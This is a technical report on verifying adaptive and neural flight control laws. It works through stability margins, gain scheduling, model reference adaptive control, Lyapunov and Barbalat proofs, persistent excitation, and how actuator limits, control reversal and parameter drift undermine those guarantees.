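# Verifying adaptive and neural flight control laws: proofs, reachability, simulation and certification studies

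## Adaptive and neural control laws and what must be shown about them

A flight control law is the set of equations an aircraft's computer uses to turn pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the elevator, ailerons and rudder. Engineers normally settle these equations before the first flight, but an adaptive control law changes some of its own numbers in flight, according to how well the aircraft is following its commands. A neural control law computes its commands with a neural network, whose numbers come from training on data. The main reason to use adaptation is to keep an aircraft controllable after an unexpected event, such as the loss of a control surface. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, cite an F-15 controller in which a neural network supplements the ordinary commands after damage or a control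 surface failure.

Regulators approve aircraft equipment on the assumption that engineers can specify, predict and verify its correct behaviour before it enters service. In *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) examined how this assumption is affected when equipment learns as it runs. They noted that industrial plants and missiles had used such systems, but civil aviation had not yet done so.

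### The feedback loop

Take an airliner cruising level at constant speed. Lift balances weight, thrust balances drag, and with the elevator at the right angle the nose neither rises nor falls. A steady flight condition of this kind is a trim condition. Now a gust pushes the nose up. Two numbers describe most of what happens in the next few seconds: the angle of attack $\alpha$, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and the pitch rate $q$, which is how fast the nose is rotating. Both count from their trim values. Together they form the state, the list of numbers that fixes how the motion will continue once the elevator movements are known. For small departures from trim the equations are linear:

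$$\dot\alpha = Z_\alpha \alpha + q + Z_\delta \delta, \qquad \dot q = M_\alpha \alpha + M_q q + M_\delta \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the elevator deflection, positive when it raises the nose. The coefficients apply only to this trim condition and change with speed and altitude.

A very simple control law is $\delta = g r - k q$, where $r$ is the pitch rate that the pilot asks for and $g$ and $k$ are constants called gains. A gyroscope measures $q$, the computer calculates $\delta$, the elevator moves, the aircraft responds, and the gyroscope measures again. This cycle is the feedback loop, and the aircraft and controller together are the closed loop. Substituting the law into the second equation replaces $M_q$ with $M_q - M_\delta k$, so the controller effectively gives the aircraft more damping. But actuators and computers take time to act, and if the gain is too large, each late correction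 overshoots the one before and the oscillation grows. Stability is therefore a property of the closed loop and cannot be determined from the controller alone.

### How engineers check an ordinary control law

Two numbers measure how far a linear loop is from that growing oscillation. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop could tolerate at its crossover frequency, where a signal goes around the loop without changing in amplitude. *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009) gives the usual requirement as 6 decibels of gain margin, which is a factor of two, and 45 degrees of phase margin at the most critical flight condition. This requirement comes from a US military specification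 and its civil-standard successor. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, 45 degrees is about a quarter of a second of extra delay.

A control law must be checked at more than one trim condition. *New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes how European manufacturers clear a fighter. The work starts with desktop analysis, then moves through piloted simulation and rigs with real hardware to formal clearance before flight test. At each combination of Mach number, altitude and angle of attack, engineers look for the worst margin that any mix of uncertainties in mass, balance and aerodynamics can produce. The number of cases grows quickly. Ten uncertain quantities, each tried only at its lowest and highest value, make 1,024 cases at a single point, and the worst case may still lie between the extremes.

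The boundaries that the margins must respect are a matter of judgement. Selier and colleagues point out that they come from practical experience rather than theoretical calculation, so a small violation leads to further investigation and does not automatically restrict the aircraft.

Simulation of the full nonlinear equations then covers what the linear analysis leaves out, such as an actuator reaching its maximum speed or an oscillation that settles at a constant size. On one benchmark fighter, the test was a full-stick pull-up, gradual and then abrupt, in which the aircraft had to stay below 29 degrees angle of attack and 7 g whatever the uncertainties. Civil manufacturers rely on this nonlinear work more than on linear analysis. Similarly, Wilkinson and colleagues observe that the US airworthiness rules for transport aircraft contain no mention of gain or phase margins. The rules require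 behavior that a test pilot can demonstrate, for example that short pitch oscillations die out quickly and that the aircraft returns to its trim speed after a disturbance.

Flight testing remains necessary because even a carefully built model can be wrong. Mansur and colleagues had a 22-state model of a research helicopter, identified from flight data and then corrected against further flights. In roll, the analysis predicted a gain margin of 7.3 decibels, close to the 7.0 measured in flight. In yaw, it predicted 13.2 decibels, but the measured margin was 5.5, below the 6-decibel requirement. The real yaw loop could therefore tolerate slightly less than a doubling of its gain, rather than the predicted increase of more than four times. The discrepancy came from a mode of motion missing from the model.

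### Gain scheduling

Gains that suit one flight condition may be useless or dangerous in another. Coldsnow (2009), in *Alternative Methods to Standby Gain Scheduling Following Air Data System Failure*, explains that air pressure on a fighter's control surfaces varies so much across its range of speeds and altitudes that a motion that is well damped at one point can be unstable at another. The accepted solution is gain scheduling, in which engineers design a controller at each of many trim conditions and store the gains in a table. The computer then looks up and interpolates the gains as airspeed and altitude change.

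Gain scheduling has a long record of success, but its theoretical basis is weaker than one might expect. Shamma and Athans, in *Analysis of Gain Scheduled Control for Linear Parameter-Varying Plants*, note that good local designs do not guarantee even the stability of the overall system without a separate analysis. Each local design treats the coefficients as constant, but they change in flight. This is the reason for the rule of thumb, discussed in *Gain Scheduling* (1992), that the scheduling variable should change slowly. Engineers can probably accept the gap in theory because the gain table is finite and fixed, so they can inspect every entry and simulate the transitions between entries.

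A schedule also depends on its sensors. In January 1995 an X-31 research jet crashed near Edwards Air Force Base after ice formed in an unheated air data probe. The flight computer received a false low airspeed and set the controls for slower flight, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Build-Up of Ice Blamed in Test Flight Crash of X-31 Jet* (1995). The aircraft began to oscillate about all its axes, pitched up past 90 degrees and became uncontrollable. The pilot ejected with serious injuries. That airframe had made 292 flights in the programme, according to NASA's *X-31 Enhanced Fighter Maneuverability Demonstrator*. The force from a control surface grows with the square of airspeed, so a schedule that compensates exactly for this will double the loop's gain if the airspeed reading is about 30 per cent too low, which uses up the whole 6-decibel margin.

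Scheduling changes gains in flight, but it is not adaptation in the sense used here. The computer selects gains that engineers worked out in advance, regardless of how well the aircraft is responding. An aircraft with a damaged tail gets the same gains as an intact one at the same speed and height.

### Model reference adaptive control

An adaptive law does use the response. In model reference adaptive control, the most common starting point in this field, the computer runs a small simulation of how the aircraft ought to behave, called the reference model, beside the real aircraft. Leave the angle of attack aside for simplicity, and let the desired pitch rate $q_m$ obey

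$$\dot q_m = -a_m q_m + a_m r, \qquad a_m > 0.$$

The tracking error is $e = q - q_m$. The control law keeps its earlier form, $\delta = g r - \hat k q$, except that the gain $\hat k$ is now an adaptive parameter, and a second equation, the adaptive law, moves it:

$$\dot{\hat k} = \gamma\, q\, e.$$

If the nose is rising faster than the reference model specifies, $q$ and $e$ are both positive, so $\hat k$ grows and the elevator opposes the motion more strongly. If the error stays at zero, $\hat k$ does not change. The constant $\gamma$ is the adaptation gain. In many designs a large value produces violent transients and poor stability, while a small one makes the controller adapt too slowly. Jacklin and colleagues estimate that a controller may have as little as a few seconds to learn to fly a changed aircraft.

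An indirect adaptive scheme estimates the aircraft's coefficients and then calculates gains from them. Adaptive augmentation leaves a conventional controller in place and adds a correction to its output.

The extra equation adds the adaptive parameter to the state, because predicting the motion now requires $\hat k$ as well as $q$ and $q_m$. Since the control law multiplies $\hat k$ by $q$, the closed loop is nonlinear even if the aircraft is linear. Gain and phase margins have an exact meaning only for linear loops with constant coefficients. An engineer can freeze $\hat k$ at some value and compute margins, but they describe a controller that is no longer adapting.

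### Fixed and learning networks

A neural network is a function built from many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed curve, often S-shaped. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match examples or score well on some measure.

If the weights stay constant after training, the neural controller is a complicated but unchanging function. In the common feedforward type, where signals never circle back, the same inputs always give the same command. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a fixed network of this sort used to measure fuel. Goodrich and Barron Associates trained it on data from a detailed model of the tanks, so that it could replace a bulky lookup table, and then fixed its weights. The network agreed well with the data at the test points, but an unsafe response could still occur between them,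 so they also developed a mathematical argument that its output stayed within bounds there. This problem is harder for a flight controller, because its output changes the inputs it will receive next.

A network that keeps learning in flight updates its weights by an adaptive law, which sets each new value to the old value plus a gain times some measure of error. Many adaptive controllers use a network in this way, so the two families overlap. The important distinction for verification is whether the weights change in flight. A modest network with ten inputs, two layers of 32 units and one output has 1,441 adjustable parameters. If these are fixed, they are constants in a function that engineers can study for as long as they like, but if the network keeps learning, they become additional states of the system.

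An adaptive control law's behaviour depends on its flight history. Two aircraft of the same type, at the same speed and height and with the same stick movement, may respond differently because one flew through turbulence an hour earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues hold that predicting an adaptive system's performance requires knowing its learning history. This dependence on history conflicts with the requirement, under the aviation software standard DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, that software in service behave as it did in testing.

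Jacklin and colleagues cite a reply from a researcher named Santhanam that adaptive software is deterministic, so the same inputs and starting values always produce the same behavior. That is true, but I would not rely on it, because the starting values include every weight, and a pilot may switch the adaptation on, or a computer may restart, at any moment of a flight. Jacklin and colleagues conclude that the real task is to show that learning converges repeatably, fast enough and without instability.

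Good control can hinder learning, because once the aircraft is flying well, its commands hardly vary and the learning algorithm may start fitting sensor noise.

### The model, the law, the code and the aircraft

Verification is checking that something meets its written requirements. Validation is checking that those requirements, or a model, suit the real purpose. Certification is the authority's formal finding that an aircraft or its equipment complies with the regulations. In mathematics, by contrast, a certificate is an object, such as a formula, that lets anyone check a claimed property of a system.

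Claims about a controller can concern four different things, and confusion between them causes a good deal of trouble:

- **The mathematical model** is a set of equations standing in for the aircraft. The helicopter's yaw margin shows how a sound calculation on a model can mislead.
- **The control law** is the rule for computing commands, including any adaptive law. A stability proof usually concerns this rule joined to a model.
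- **The code** is what the flight computer executes. It works in time steps with rounded numbers, and an adaptive law that is stable as a differential equation can oscillate if the steps are too coarse for its adaptation gain.
- **The aircraft** has flexible structure, worn actuators and iced probes, and it flies in real weather.

The table sorts the main kinds of evidence by what a successful result covers. No single kind covers all states, unlimited time and the real aircraft at once, but regulators set numerical failure-rate targets for the aircraft in service.

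| Kind of evidence | States covered | Time covered | Subject of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain and phase margins | Small departures from each trim condition checked | Unlimited | Linear model with fixed gains |
| Lyapunov proof, using an energy-like function of the state | All states, or all in a stated region | Unlimited | Model and control law, under the proof's assumptions |
| Computed certificate | All states in a computed or assumed region | Usually unlimited | Simplified model and control law |
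| Reachable set, containing every state the loop can get to | All states from a chosen starting set | Usually finite | Model and control law |
| Falsification, an optimiser's search for a violation | Sampled, by the optimiser | Finite | Simulation, sometimes with the flight code |
| Random simulation | Sampled, at random | Finite | Simulation, sometimes with the flight code |
| Flight test | Sampled, by the test team | Finite | The aircraft and its installed code |

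## How a stability proof for an adaptive control law works

A Lyapunov proof covers every path that the aircraft's motion and the changing gain can take together, unlike margins computed with the gain frozen. It does not require solving the equations.

### Lyapunov's method

The method goes back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's doctoral thesis, *The General Problem of the Stability of Motion*. *Lecture 4 — Lyapunov Stability*, from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), summarizes the idea: a system that dissipates its total energy must be stable. A marble released inside a bowl loses energy to friction, so it can never climb above its starting height, whatever route it takes.

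A control loop usually has no physical energy that is useful in this way, so the engineer constructs a substitute, called a Lyapunov function $V$. It is zero at the trim condition, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. The state therefore never leaves the region where $V$ is at most its starting value $V(0)$. If $V$ strictly decreases everywhere except at trim, the state also returns to trim.

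Take a single number $x$, say the departure of the pitch rate from trim, with

$$\dot x = a x + u.$$

Here $u$ is the control and $a$ is a constant of the aircraft. If $a$ is positive, the aircraft is unstable on its own. An engineer who knew $a$ could set $u = -(a+3)x$, which gives $\dot x = -3x$. If $V = x^2/2$, then $\dot V = x\dot x = -3x^2 = -6V$, so $V$ decays exponentially.

### The proof with an unknown coefficient

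Now suppose that $a$ is unknown. A simple adaptive controller is

$$u = -kx, \qquad \dot k = \gamma x^2,$$

where $k$ is the adaptive parameter and $\gamma$ the adaptation gain. The gain rises for as long as $x$ differs from zero. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois call this a universal regulator, because it works for every value of $a$, and describe it as a search through the possible gains until one works. It also works when the control's effectiveness is unknown but positive, a case that appears in the University of Illinois' *ECE 517 Homework 1*.

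The old function $V = x^2/2$ is no longer enough. Its rate of change is $(a-k)x^2$, which is positive until $k$ exceeds $a$. The remedy is to add a second term for the gain:

$$V = \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{(k-k^*)^2}{2\gamma}, \qquad k^* = a+3.$$

Differentiating and substituting the two equations gives

$$\dot V = (a-k)x^2 + (k-k^*)x^2 = (a-k^*)x^2 = -3x^2.$$

The changing gain $k$ has cancelled out. While $x$ is still growing, the gain term falls by more than enough to offset this growth. The number $k^*$ contains the unknown $a$, but $k^*$ appears only in the proof and the flight computer never uses it. The 3 is arbitrary, and any positive number would work.

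The adaptive law is chosen to produce this cancellation. An earlier law, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusted each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared tracking error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes how this could make the loop unstable, especially with a lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. During the 1960s, researchers began choosing a Lyapunov function first, then an adaptive law that removed the unknown terms from its derivative.

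### Barbalat's lemma

So far the proof shows only that $V$ never increases, which keeps $x$ and $k$ bounded. It does not show that they converge to their proper values, because $\dot V = -3x^2$ is zero whenever $x$ is zero, whatever the value of $k$.

Integrating $\dot V$ over all time adds something:

$$3\int_0^\infty x^2\,dt \le V(0).$$

The area under $x^2$ is therefore finite, but this alone does not guarantee that $x$ converges to zero. For example, suppose $x$ consists of pulses of height 1, one every second, with widths of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a second and so on. The total area under $x^2$ is 1, but $x$ does not converge to zero because it returns to 1 every second.

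Barbalat's lemma excludes this possibility. In the form given in *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* (2019), a signal with a finite total area goes to zero if it is uniformly continuous, and a bounded rate of change is enough to ensure that. The pulses fail the test because their edges become ever steeper. In the adaptive loop, $x$ and $k$ stay within limits, so $\dot x = (a-k)x$ does as well, and $x^2$ cannot form ever-steeper pulses. Hence $x$ goes to zero. (For this small example another standard theorem, LaSalle's, would do the same job, but its usual form does not cover equations that change with time, as they do once a pilot supplies varying commands.)

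The gain $k$ also settles, because it can only rise and has an upper limit, but its final value depends on the initial disturbance $x(0)$. For $a = 2$ and $k(0) = 0$, the final gain is $2 + \sqrt{4 + \gamma x(0)^2}$. With $\gamma = 10$, an initial disturbance of 0.1 leaves the gain at 4.02 and a disturbance of 2 leaves it at 8.63. Neither value is the "true" gain or $k^* = 5$. The controller stops adapting when the error has gone, whether or not the gain accurately reflects the aircraft's dynamics.

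### One proof, two very different flights

The example is simple enough to solve exactly. Dividing the equation for $x^2$ by the equation for $k$ removes time, and for $a = 2$, $x(0) = 1$ and $k(0) = 0$ the result is

$$x^2 = 1 + \frac{4k - k^2}{\gamma}.$$

The disturbance grows until $k$ reaches 2, where it peaks at $\sqrt{1 + 4/\gamma}$, and then shrinks to zero. The Lyapunov function also limits $x$ to at most $\sqrt{1 + 25/\gamma}$, because $x^2/2$ can never exceed $V(0)$.

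| | $\gamma = 10$ | $\gamma = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Actual peak of $x$ | 1.18 | 6.40 |
| Time of the peak | 0.16 s | 1.26 s |
| Limit from the Lyapunov function with $k^* = 5$ | 1.87 | 15.8 |
| Final gain $k$ | 5.74 | 4.02 |

If one unit of $x$ is 5 degrees per second of pitch rate, the aircraft with slow adaptation reaches 32 degrees per second. A crew would consider this very different from what happens with faster adaptation, but the convergence proof is the same for both. The Illinois notes list possibly poor transient behaviour as the drawback of this controller.

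The proof does contain information about the transient. Much of the slack in the table comes from the arbitrary choice of $k^* = 3$. As $k^*$ moves down towards $a$, the limit on $x$ falls to $\sqrt{1 + 4/\gamma}$, which is exactly the real peak. The harder problem is that an engineer does not know $a$. If the engineer knows only that $a$ lies between 0 and 4, the best limit for $\gamma = 10$ is $\sqrt{1 + 16/10}$, about 1.61. Calculating a limit on the transient therefore requires a known range for $a$, which the proof of convergence did not need.

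The peak keeps falling as $\gamma$ rises, so this calculation gives no reason to stop at $\gamma = 10$. The real limits on the adaptation gain come from lags and other dynamics that the equation $\dot x = ax + u$ leaves out.

### Reference models and several states

An aircraft controller has to follow commands and handle more than one state. Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues (2015) set out the usual argument in *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability*. Let $x$ now be a vector, such as angle of attack and pitch rate, and write the aircraft and the reference model as

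$$\dot x = Ax + B(u - \theta^{\mathsf T}x), \qquad \dot x_m = Ax_m + Br.$$

The matrix $A$ describes the desired, stable motion, and $\theta$ holds the unknown coefficients. The control $u = \hat\theta^{\mathsf T}x + r$ adds the command $r$ to a term meant to cancel the unknown part. With tracking error $e = x - x_m$ and parameter error $\tilde\theta = \hat\theta - \theta$, subtraction gives $\dot e = Ae + B\tilde\theta^{\mathsf T}x$.

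Because $A$ is stable, for any positive definite matrix $Q$ there is a positive definite matrix $P$ with $A^{\mathsf T}P + PA = -Q$. Including an adaptation gain, the adaptive law and Lyapunov function are

$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\gamma\, x\, e^{\mathsf T}PB, \qquad V = e^{\mathsf T}Pe + \frac{\tilde\theta^{\mathsf T}\tilde\theta}{\gamma},$$

and the unknown terms cancel as before, leaving $\dot V = -e^{\mathsf T}Qe$. The rest also follows the scalar case. Both errors stay within limits, the reference model's state does so by design, and therefore $x$ and $\dot e$ do too. The area under the squared error is finite, and Barbalat's lemma takes $e$ to zero.

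The size of the error is at most $\sqrt{V(0)/P_{\min}}$, where $P_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $P$. When the aircraft starts on the reference trajectory, this bound equals the initial parameter error divided by $\sqrt{\gamma P_{\min}}$. Increasing the adaptation gain $\gamma$ by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 10, again assuming the model is complete.

### Networks and ultimate bounds

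So far the unknown part has been $\theta^{\mathsf T}x$, a fixed list of coefficients multiplying the state, but aerodynamic forces after damage may not have such a simple form. The usual extension replaces $\theta^{\mathsf T}x$ with a network, $w^{\mathsf T}\phi(x)$, in which each entry of $\phi$ is a fixed basis function and the adaptive law changes only the weights $w$. A common choice is the radial basis function, a smooth bump centred on one point of the state space. *Adaptive Control* (Lavretsky, 2024), a lecture course by a Boeing engineer, covers this approach, from first-order systems to networks of sigmoids and radial basis functions.

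A finite network will not reproduce the unknown function exactly. Even with the best possible weights, there is an approximation error $\varepsilon(x)$. Suppose its size is at most $\bar\varepsilon$ in the region where the aircraft flies. For a single tracking error with the same decay rate of 3, the calculation now ends with

$$\dot V \le -|e|\,\bigl(3|e| - \bar\varepsilon\bigr).$$

This is negative only while $|e|$ is larger than $\bar\varepsilon/3$. For smaller errors $V$ may rise, so the proof no longer shows that the error converges to zero. At best it gives an ultimate bound, a size below which the error eventually stays.

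One way to obtain such a bound is to use a deadzone, so that only the part of the error above $\bar\varepsilon/3$ drives the adaptation. The earlier argument then applies to this excess, and Barbalat's lemma shows that it converges to zero. *Nonparametric adaptive control and prediction* (2021) describes this as a typical use of the lemma. The designer must know $\bar\varepsilon$ in advance.

Without a deadzone, the weights need another restraint, such as projection, and the guarantee is looser. If the weight error has size at most 1, with $\bar\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\gamma = 10$, the Lyapunov argument gives an ultimate bound of about 0.33 instead of 0.1. An error with a small bound can also still oscillate quickly. *Nonparametric adaptive control and prediction* gives the example of a sine wave of amplitude $\varepsilon$ whose acceleration never exceeds $\omega$ but whose rate reaches $\sqrt{\varepsilon\omega}$.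 With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\omega = 100$, the rate reaches 1, a hundred times the error's amplitude.

The same kind of result appears when the ideal parameters change in flight. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008) added an adaptive correction to a gain-scheduled controller with 44 operating points for a simulated X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft. Interpolation between these points left a residual error, and $V$ was guaranteed to decrease only outside a bounded set of tracking and parameter errors. They gave formulas for this set but did not calculate its size for the X-15.

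In the simulation, a control surface lost 20 per cent of its effectiveness after 30 seconds. The scheduled controller alone became unstable, and an adaptive controller without the schedule remained stable but oscillated undesirably. The combined controller continued to follow its commands. This is useful evidence for the combination, but it comes from the simulation, not the theorem.

### Persistent excitation

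None of these proofs guarantees that the parameter estimates become correct. The estimates can be relied on to do so only if the flight data contain enough information to distinguish the parameters. For example, if angle of attack and pitch rate always vary in proportion to each other, the response determines only one combination of their two coefficients.

Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. In the definition used by *Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (2021), the signals $x$ that multiply the parameters are persistently exciting if there are a window length $T$ and a constant $m > 0$ such that

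$$\int_t^{t+T} x\,x^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau \ge m I \quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Every window of length $T$ must therefore contain at least a fixed amount of movement in every direction of the state space. The scalar regulator fails this test by succeeding at its task, since $x$ dies away and later windows contain almost nothing.

When the condition holds, the tracking error and the parameter error both decay exponentially to zero. Exponential decay matters for verification because it gives a system some tolerance of disturbances. But an engineer can choose only the command $r$, not the aircraft's response $x$. Jenkins and colleagues proved that a sufficiently varied command does not guarantee exponential stability from every starting point, as researchers had often assumed it would.

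Their counterexample has one state and a constant command. With simple numbers, the equations are

$$\dot x = -(1 - \tilde\theta)x + 1, \qquad \dot{\tilde\theta} = -x(x-1),$$

and the reference model stays at 1. For one parameter, a constant nonzero signal is exciting enough. Now start with $\tilde\theta$ far below zero, so that the feedback is much too strong. It holds $x$ close to zero, and because the adaptation rate contains $x$ as a factor, learning almost stops. Starting from an error of $-10$ with $x$ already held down in this way, the parameter error takes about 48 seconds to halve. From $-100$ it takes more than an hour. An exponentially stable system would need no longer for the larger error. Throughout that hour the aircraft would barely respond to the command, and it would still be true that $e$ goes to zero.

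### Guarantees about the transient

A stronger guarantee would limit the response at every moment. Shahab and Miller (2024) prove one in *Revisiting Model Reference Adaptive Control* for a widely used controller that works in time steps. At each step it corrects its parameter estimate in proportion to the prediction error, divided by $\mu$ plus the squared size of the recent signals, where the constant $\mu$ prevents division by nearly zero. Projection then returns the estimate to a known, bounded set. If $z(t)$ collects recent inputs and outputs, $r$ is the command and $w$ the disturbance, their bound is

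$$\|z(t)\| \le C\lambda^{t-t_0}\|z(t_0)\| + C\sqrt{\mu} + \sum_{j=t_0}^{t-1} C\lambda^{t-j-1}\bigl(|r(j)| + |w(j+1)|\bigr) + C|r(t)|,$$

with $\lambda$ below 1. Apart from the offset $C\sqrt\mu$, a stable linear system obeys a bound of the same form. The effect of the starting state fades exponentially, and so does that of each past gust. With $\lambda = 0.9$, a gust's contribution to the bound falls below 1 per cent of its initial size after 44 steps. Earlier proofs for this controller generally showed only that bounded disturbances give bounded signals, which leaves open the possibility that a slightly larger gust produces a vastly larger response.

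The result holds without persistent excitation. This is consistent with the slow learning that Jenkins and colleagues found, because the result bounds the aircraft's signals, not the parameter error, and projection rules out arbitrarily bad parameter estimates. The result also extends to slowly changing aircraft and to a small amount of unmodelled dynamics. Its weakness for certification is that Shahab and Miller prove a suitable constant $C$ exists but do not calculate it, so the theorem would hold whether $C$ were 2 or 2,000.

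The 2024 result excludes non-minimum-phase systems, including many whose output first moves the wrong way. A conventional aircraft, for example, initially loses altitude when the pilot raises the nose, because the tail pushes the whole aircraft down. The controller in Shahab's *Adaptive Control with Set-Point Tracking and Linear-like Closed-loop Behavior* (2025) can hold a constant set point for such systems, and it completely removes the effect of a constant disturbance. The proof again shows that the constant in its bound exists but doesn't give its value. The exponential bound in *Data-Driven Robust Model Reference Adaptive Control with Parameter Convergence* (2026) also has unspecified constants, and it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the time before decay begins.

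A proof can give explicit limits on the state and the adaptive command when the designer supplies more information. *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (2026) uses L1 adaptive control, in which the correction passes through a low-pass filter. The proof compares the real loop with a hypothetical one in which the uncertainty is known exactly. These limits hold if the controller updates its estimate often enough to satisfy a stated inequality. To check that inequality, an engineer needs a numerical bound on how sharply the uncertain forces can vary with the state.

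*Output Feedback Adaptive Performance Control* (2026) addresses aircraft-like problems in which sensors do not measure every state and an observer must estimate the rest. It proves that the observer's error stays inside a time-varying boundary throughout the initial transient. If the error ever reached the boundary, there would be a first moment when it did. Up to that moment all the conditions of the proof hold, and they imply that the error is still strictly inside the boundary, which is a contradiction. The argument works only if the error starts far enough inside the boundary, so the designer must know a bound on the initial estimation error before switching on the controller.

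## What the stability proofs assume

The scalar controller $u = -kx$, $\dot k = \gamma x^2$ stabilises $\dot x = ax + u$ for every value of $a$, so the designer does not need to know $a$. The equation does assume that the control pushes in the expected direction, that it acts at once and with unlimited force, and that nothing else disturbs the motion. The examples below keep $a = 2$, mostly with $\gamma = 10$ and $k(0) = 0$, and change one of these assumptions at a time.

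### The direction of the controls

In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (2011), Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues write the standard problem as $\dot x = Ax + b\lambda u$. The designer need not know $A$ or the size of $\lambda$, but must know the sign of $\lambda$, which determines which way the aircraft moves when a control surface deflects.

If the sign in the scalar example is wrong, the loop becomes $\dot x = (2 + k)x$. As $x$ grows, it raises $k$, which makes $x$ grow faster. Starting from $x(0) = 1$, the solution reaches infinity after 0.36 seconds. Slower adaptation, with $\gamma = 0.1$, only postpones this to 1.28 seconds.

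Controls can reverse on a real aircraft. An aileron deflected downwards adds lift near the back of the wing, which twists a flexible wing nose-down and removes some of that lift. The twist grows with airspeed, and above a certain speed it removes more lift than the aileron adds. Reish and Chowdhary (2014), in *Concurrent learning adaptive control for systems with unknown sign of control effectiveness*, cite this as a case that most model reference adaptive methods cannot handle. Recent proofs for damaged aircraft still exclude it. For example, *Robust Adaptive Sliding-Mode Control for Damaged Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2026) assumes a limit on each control's loss of effectiveness, so damage can weaken a control but not reverse it.

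The survey *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes a method for systems whose control direction is unknown. The controller multiplies its command by a Nussbaum function, which swings between positive and negative values of growing size. If the current direction is wrong, the state moves away from its target until the function changes sign. The survey's example is $N(\zeta) = e^{\zeta^2}\cos(\pi\zeta/2)$, which equals 1 at $\zeta = 0$, about $-55$ at $\zeta = 2$ and about 8.9 million at $\zeta = 4$. *Adaptive Control with Global Exponential Stability for Parameter-Varying Nonlinear Systems* (2022) obtained convergence to zero with such a controller in a simulated roll example with an unknown control direction, but left the large peaks it produces as an open problem. An aircraft with limited control power may not survive a command in the wrong direction close to the ground.

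### Uncertainty that the controls cannot reach

A controller can cancel only forces that its control surfaces can produce. The proofs therefore assume matched uncertainty, meaning the unknown term enters the equations through the same matrix as the control, as in $B(u + f(x))$.

The two pitch equations from the start of the report show how this assumption fails. Suppose wing damage changes only $Z_\alpha$, the coefficient that relates angle of attack to lift. An elevator correction $\theta\alpha$ adds $Z_\delta\theta\alpha$ to the angle-of-attack equation and $M_\delta\theta\alpha$ to the pitch-rate equation. Cancelling the damage would require $Z_\delta\theta$ to equal minus the change in $Z_\alpha$ and $M_\delta\theta$ to equal zero. No value of $\theta$ does both, because $M_\delta$ is not zero, so the "ideal gain" on which the Lyapunov function depends does not exist.

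In *An Optimal Control Modification to Model-Reference Adaptive Control for Fast Adaptation* (2008), Nguyen, Krishnakumar and Boskovic avoid unmatched uncertainty in their NASA design for a damaged transport aircraft by keeping only the roll, pitch and yaw rates in the state. Aileron, elevator and rudder can together produce any combination of the three angular accelerations, so all the uncertainty is matched. This requires the model to hold angle of attack and sideslip at fixed trim values, although in flight a pitch rate immediately starts to change the angle of attack.

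### Parameters that change

The proof also assumes that $k^* = a + 3$ is constant. If $a$ varies, $\dot V$ gains an extra term, $-(k - k^*)\dot a/\gamma$, which can be positive and, when $x$ is small, larger than the $3x^2$ that the proof relies on to keep $\dot V$ from being positive. Fuel burn changes an aircraft's coefficients slowly, but a stall or a broken surface can change them within a second.

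A single jump in $a$ is easier to handle than continual variation because the proof can restart from the new value of $V$, but the jump still produces a new transient. Suppose the gain has settled at 5.74, as in the earlier example, and $a$ jumps from 2 to 8. Any remaining disturbance, however small, then grows to at least 0.71 before the gain is high enough to shrink it.

### Sensors and actuators

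Most of the proofs so far assume a control law that uses the whole state. Gyroscopes measure rotation rates well, but angle of attack comes from external vanes or probes, which can ice up, as the air data probe on the X-31 did. Often no sensor measures wing bending. An observer can estimate a missing state, but its error then enters the adaptive law as a further disturbance.

Real actuators also have limits. If $|u|$ cannot exceed 1, no controller can recover from a state beyond $x = 0.5$, because the natural motion $2x$ is then stronger than the full control. The adaptive controller starts with zero gain, so the disturbance grows before the gain is large enough to stop it. Without the actuator limit, $x$ always peaks at $\sqrt{4/\gamma}$ or more, which is 0.63 for $\gamma = 10$. At that adaptation gain, $x$ therefore passes 0.5 from every nonzero start while the command is still well below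 its limit, and after that even full deflection is too weak. A fixed gain of 5 would have recovered from every disturbance below 0.5. The adaptation gain $\gamma$ has to exceed 16 before the adaptive controller can recover from even the smallest disturbance.

### Parameter drift

Next, add a small constant disturbance $d$, such as the effect of a slightly bent control surface:

$$\dot x = (2 - k)x + d, \qquad \dot k = \gamma x^2.$$

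The state can no longer settle at zero. Once $k$ is above 2, $x$ stays close to $d/(k-2)$, so the gain rises at the rate $\gamma d^2/(k-2)^2$. Integrating gives approximately

$$(k-2)^3 = 3\gamma d^2 t.$$

The adaptive law never lowers the gain $k$, so it rises forever. This slow change in an adaptive parameter without useful learning is called parameter drift. With $\gamma = 10$ and $d = 0.1$, the gain is about 4.6 after one minute and 7.6 after ten minutes. In the ideal equation, the drift is harmless, and the error shrinks as the gain rises.

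But suppose the control takes 0.1 seconds to act. For a fixed gain, the loop $\dot x(t) = 2x(t) - kx(t - 0.1)$ is unstable when $k$ exceeds about 14.5, where it starts to oscillate a little more than twice a second. Drift brings the gain to this value after about 6,400 seconds, or 1.8 hours, and the growing oscillation then raises $k$ faster. A simulation of one minute, or even one hour, would show tracking slowly improving.

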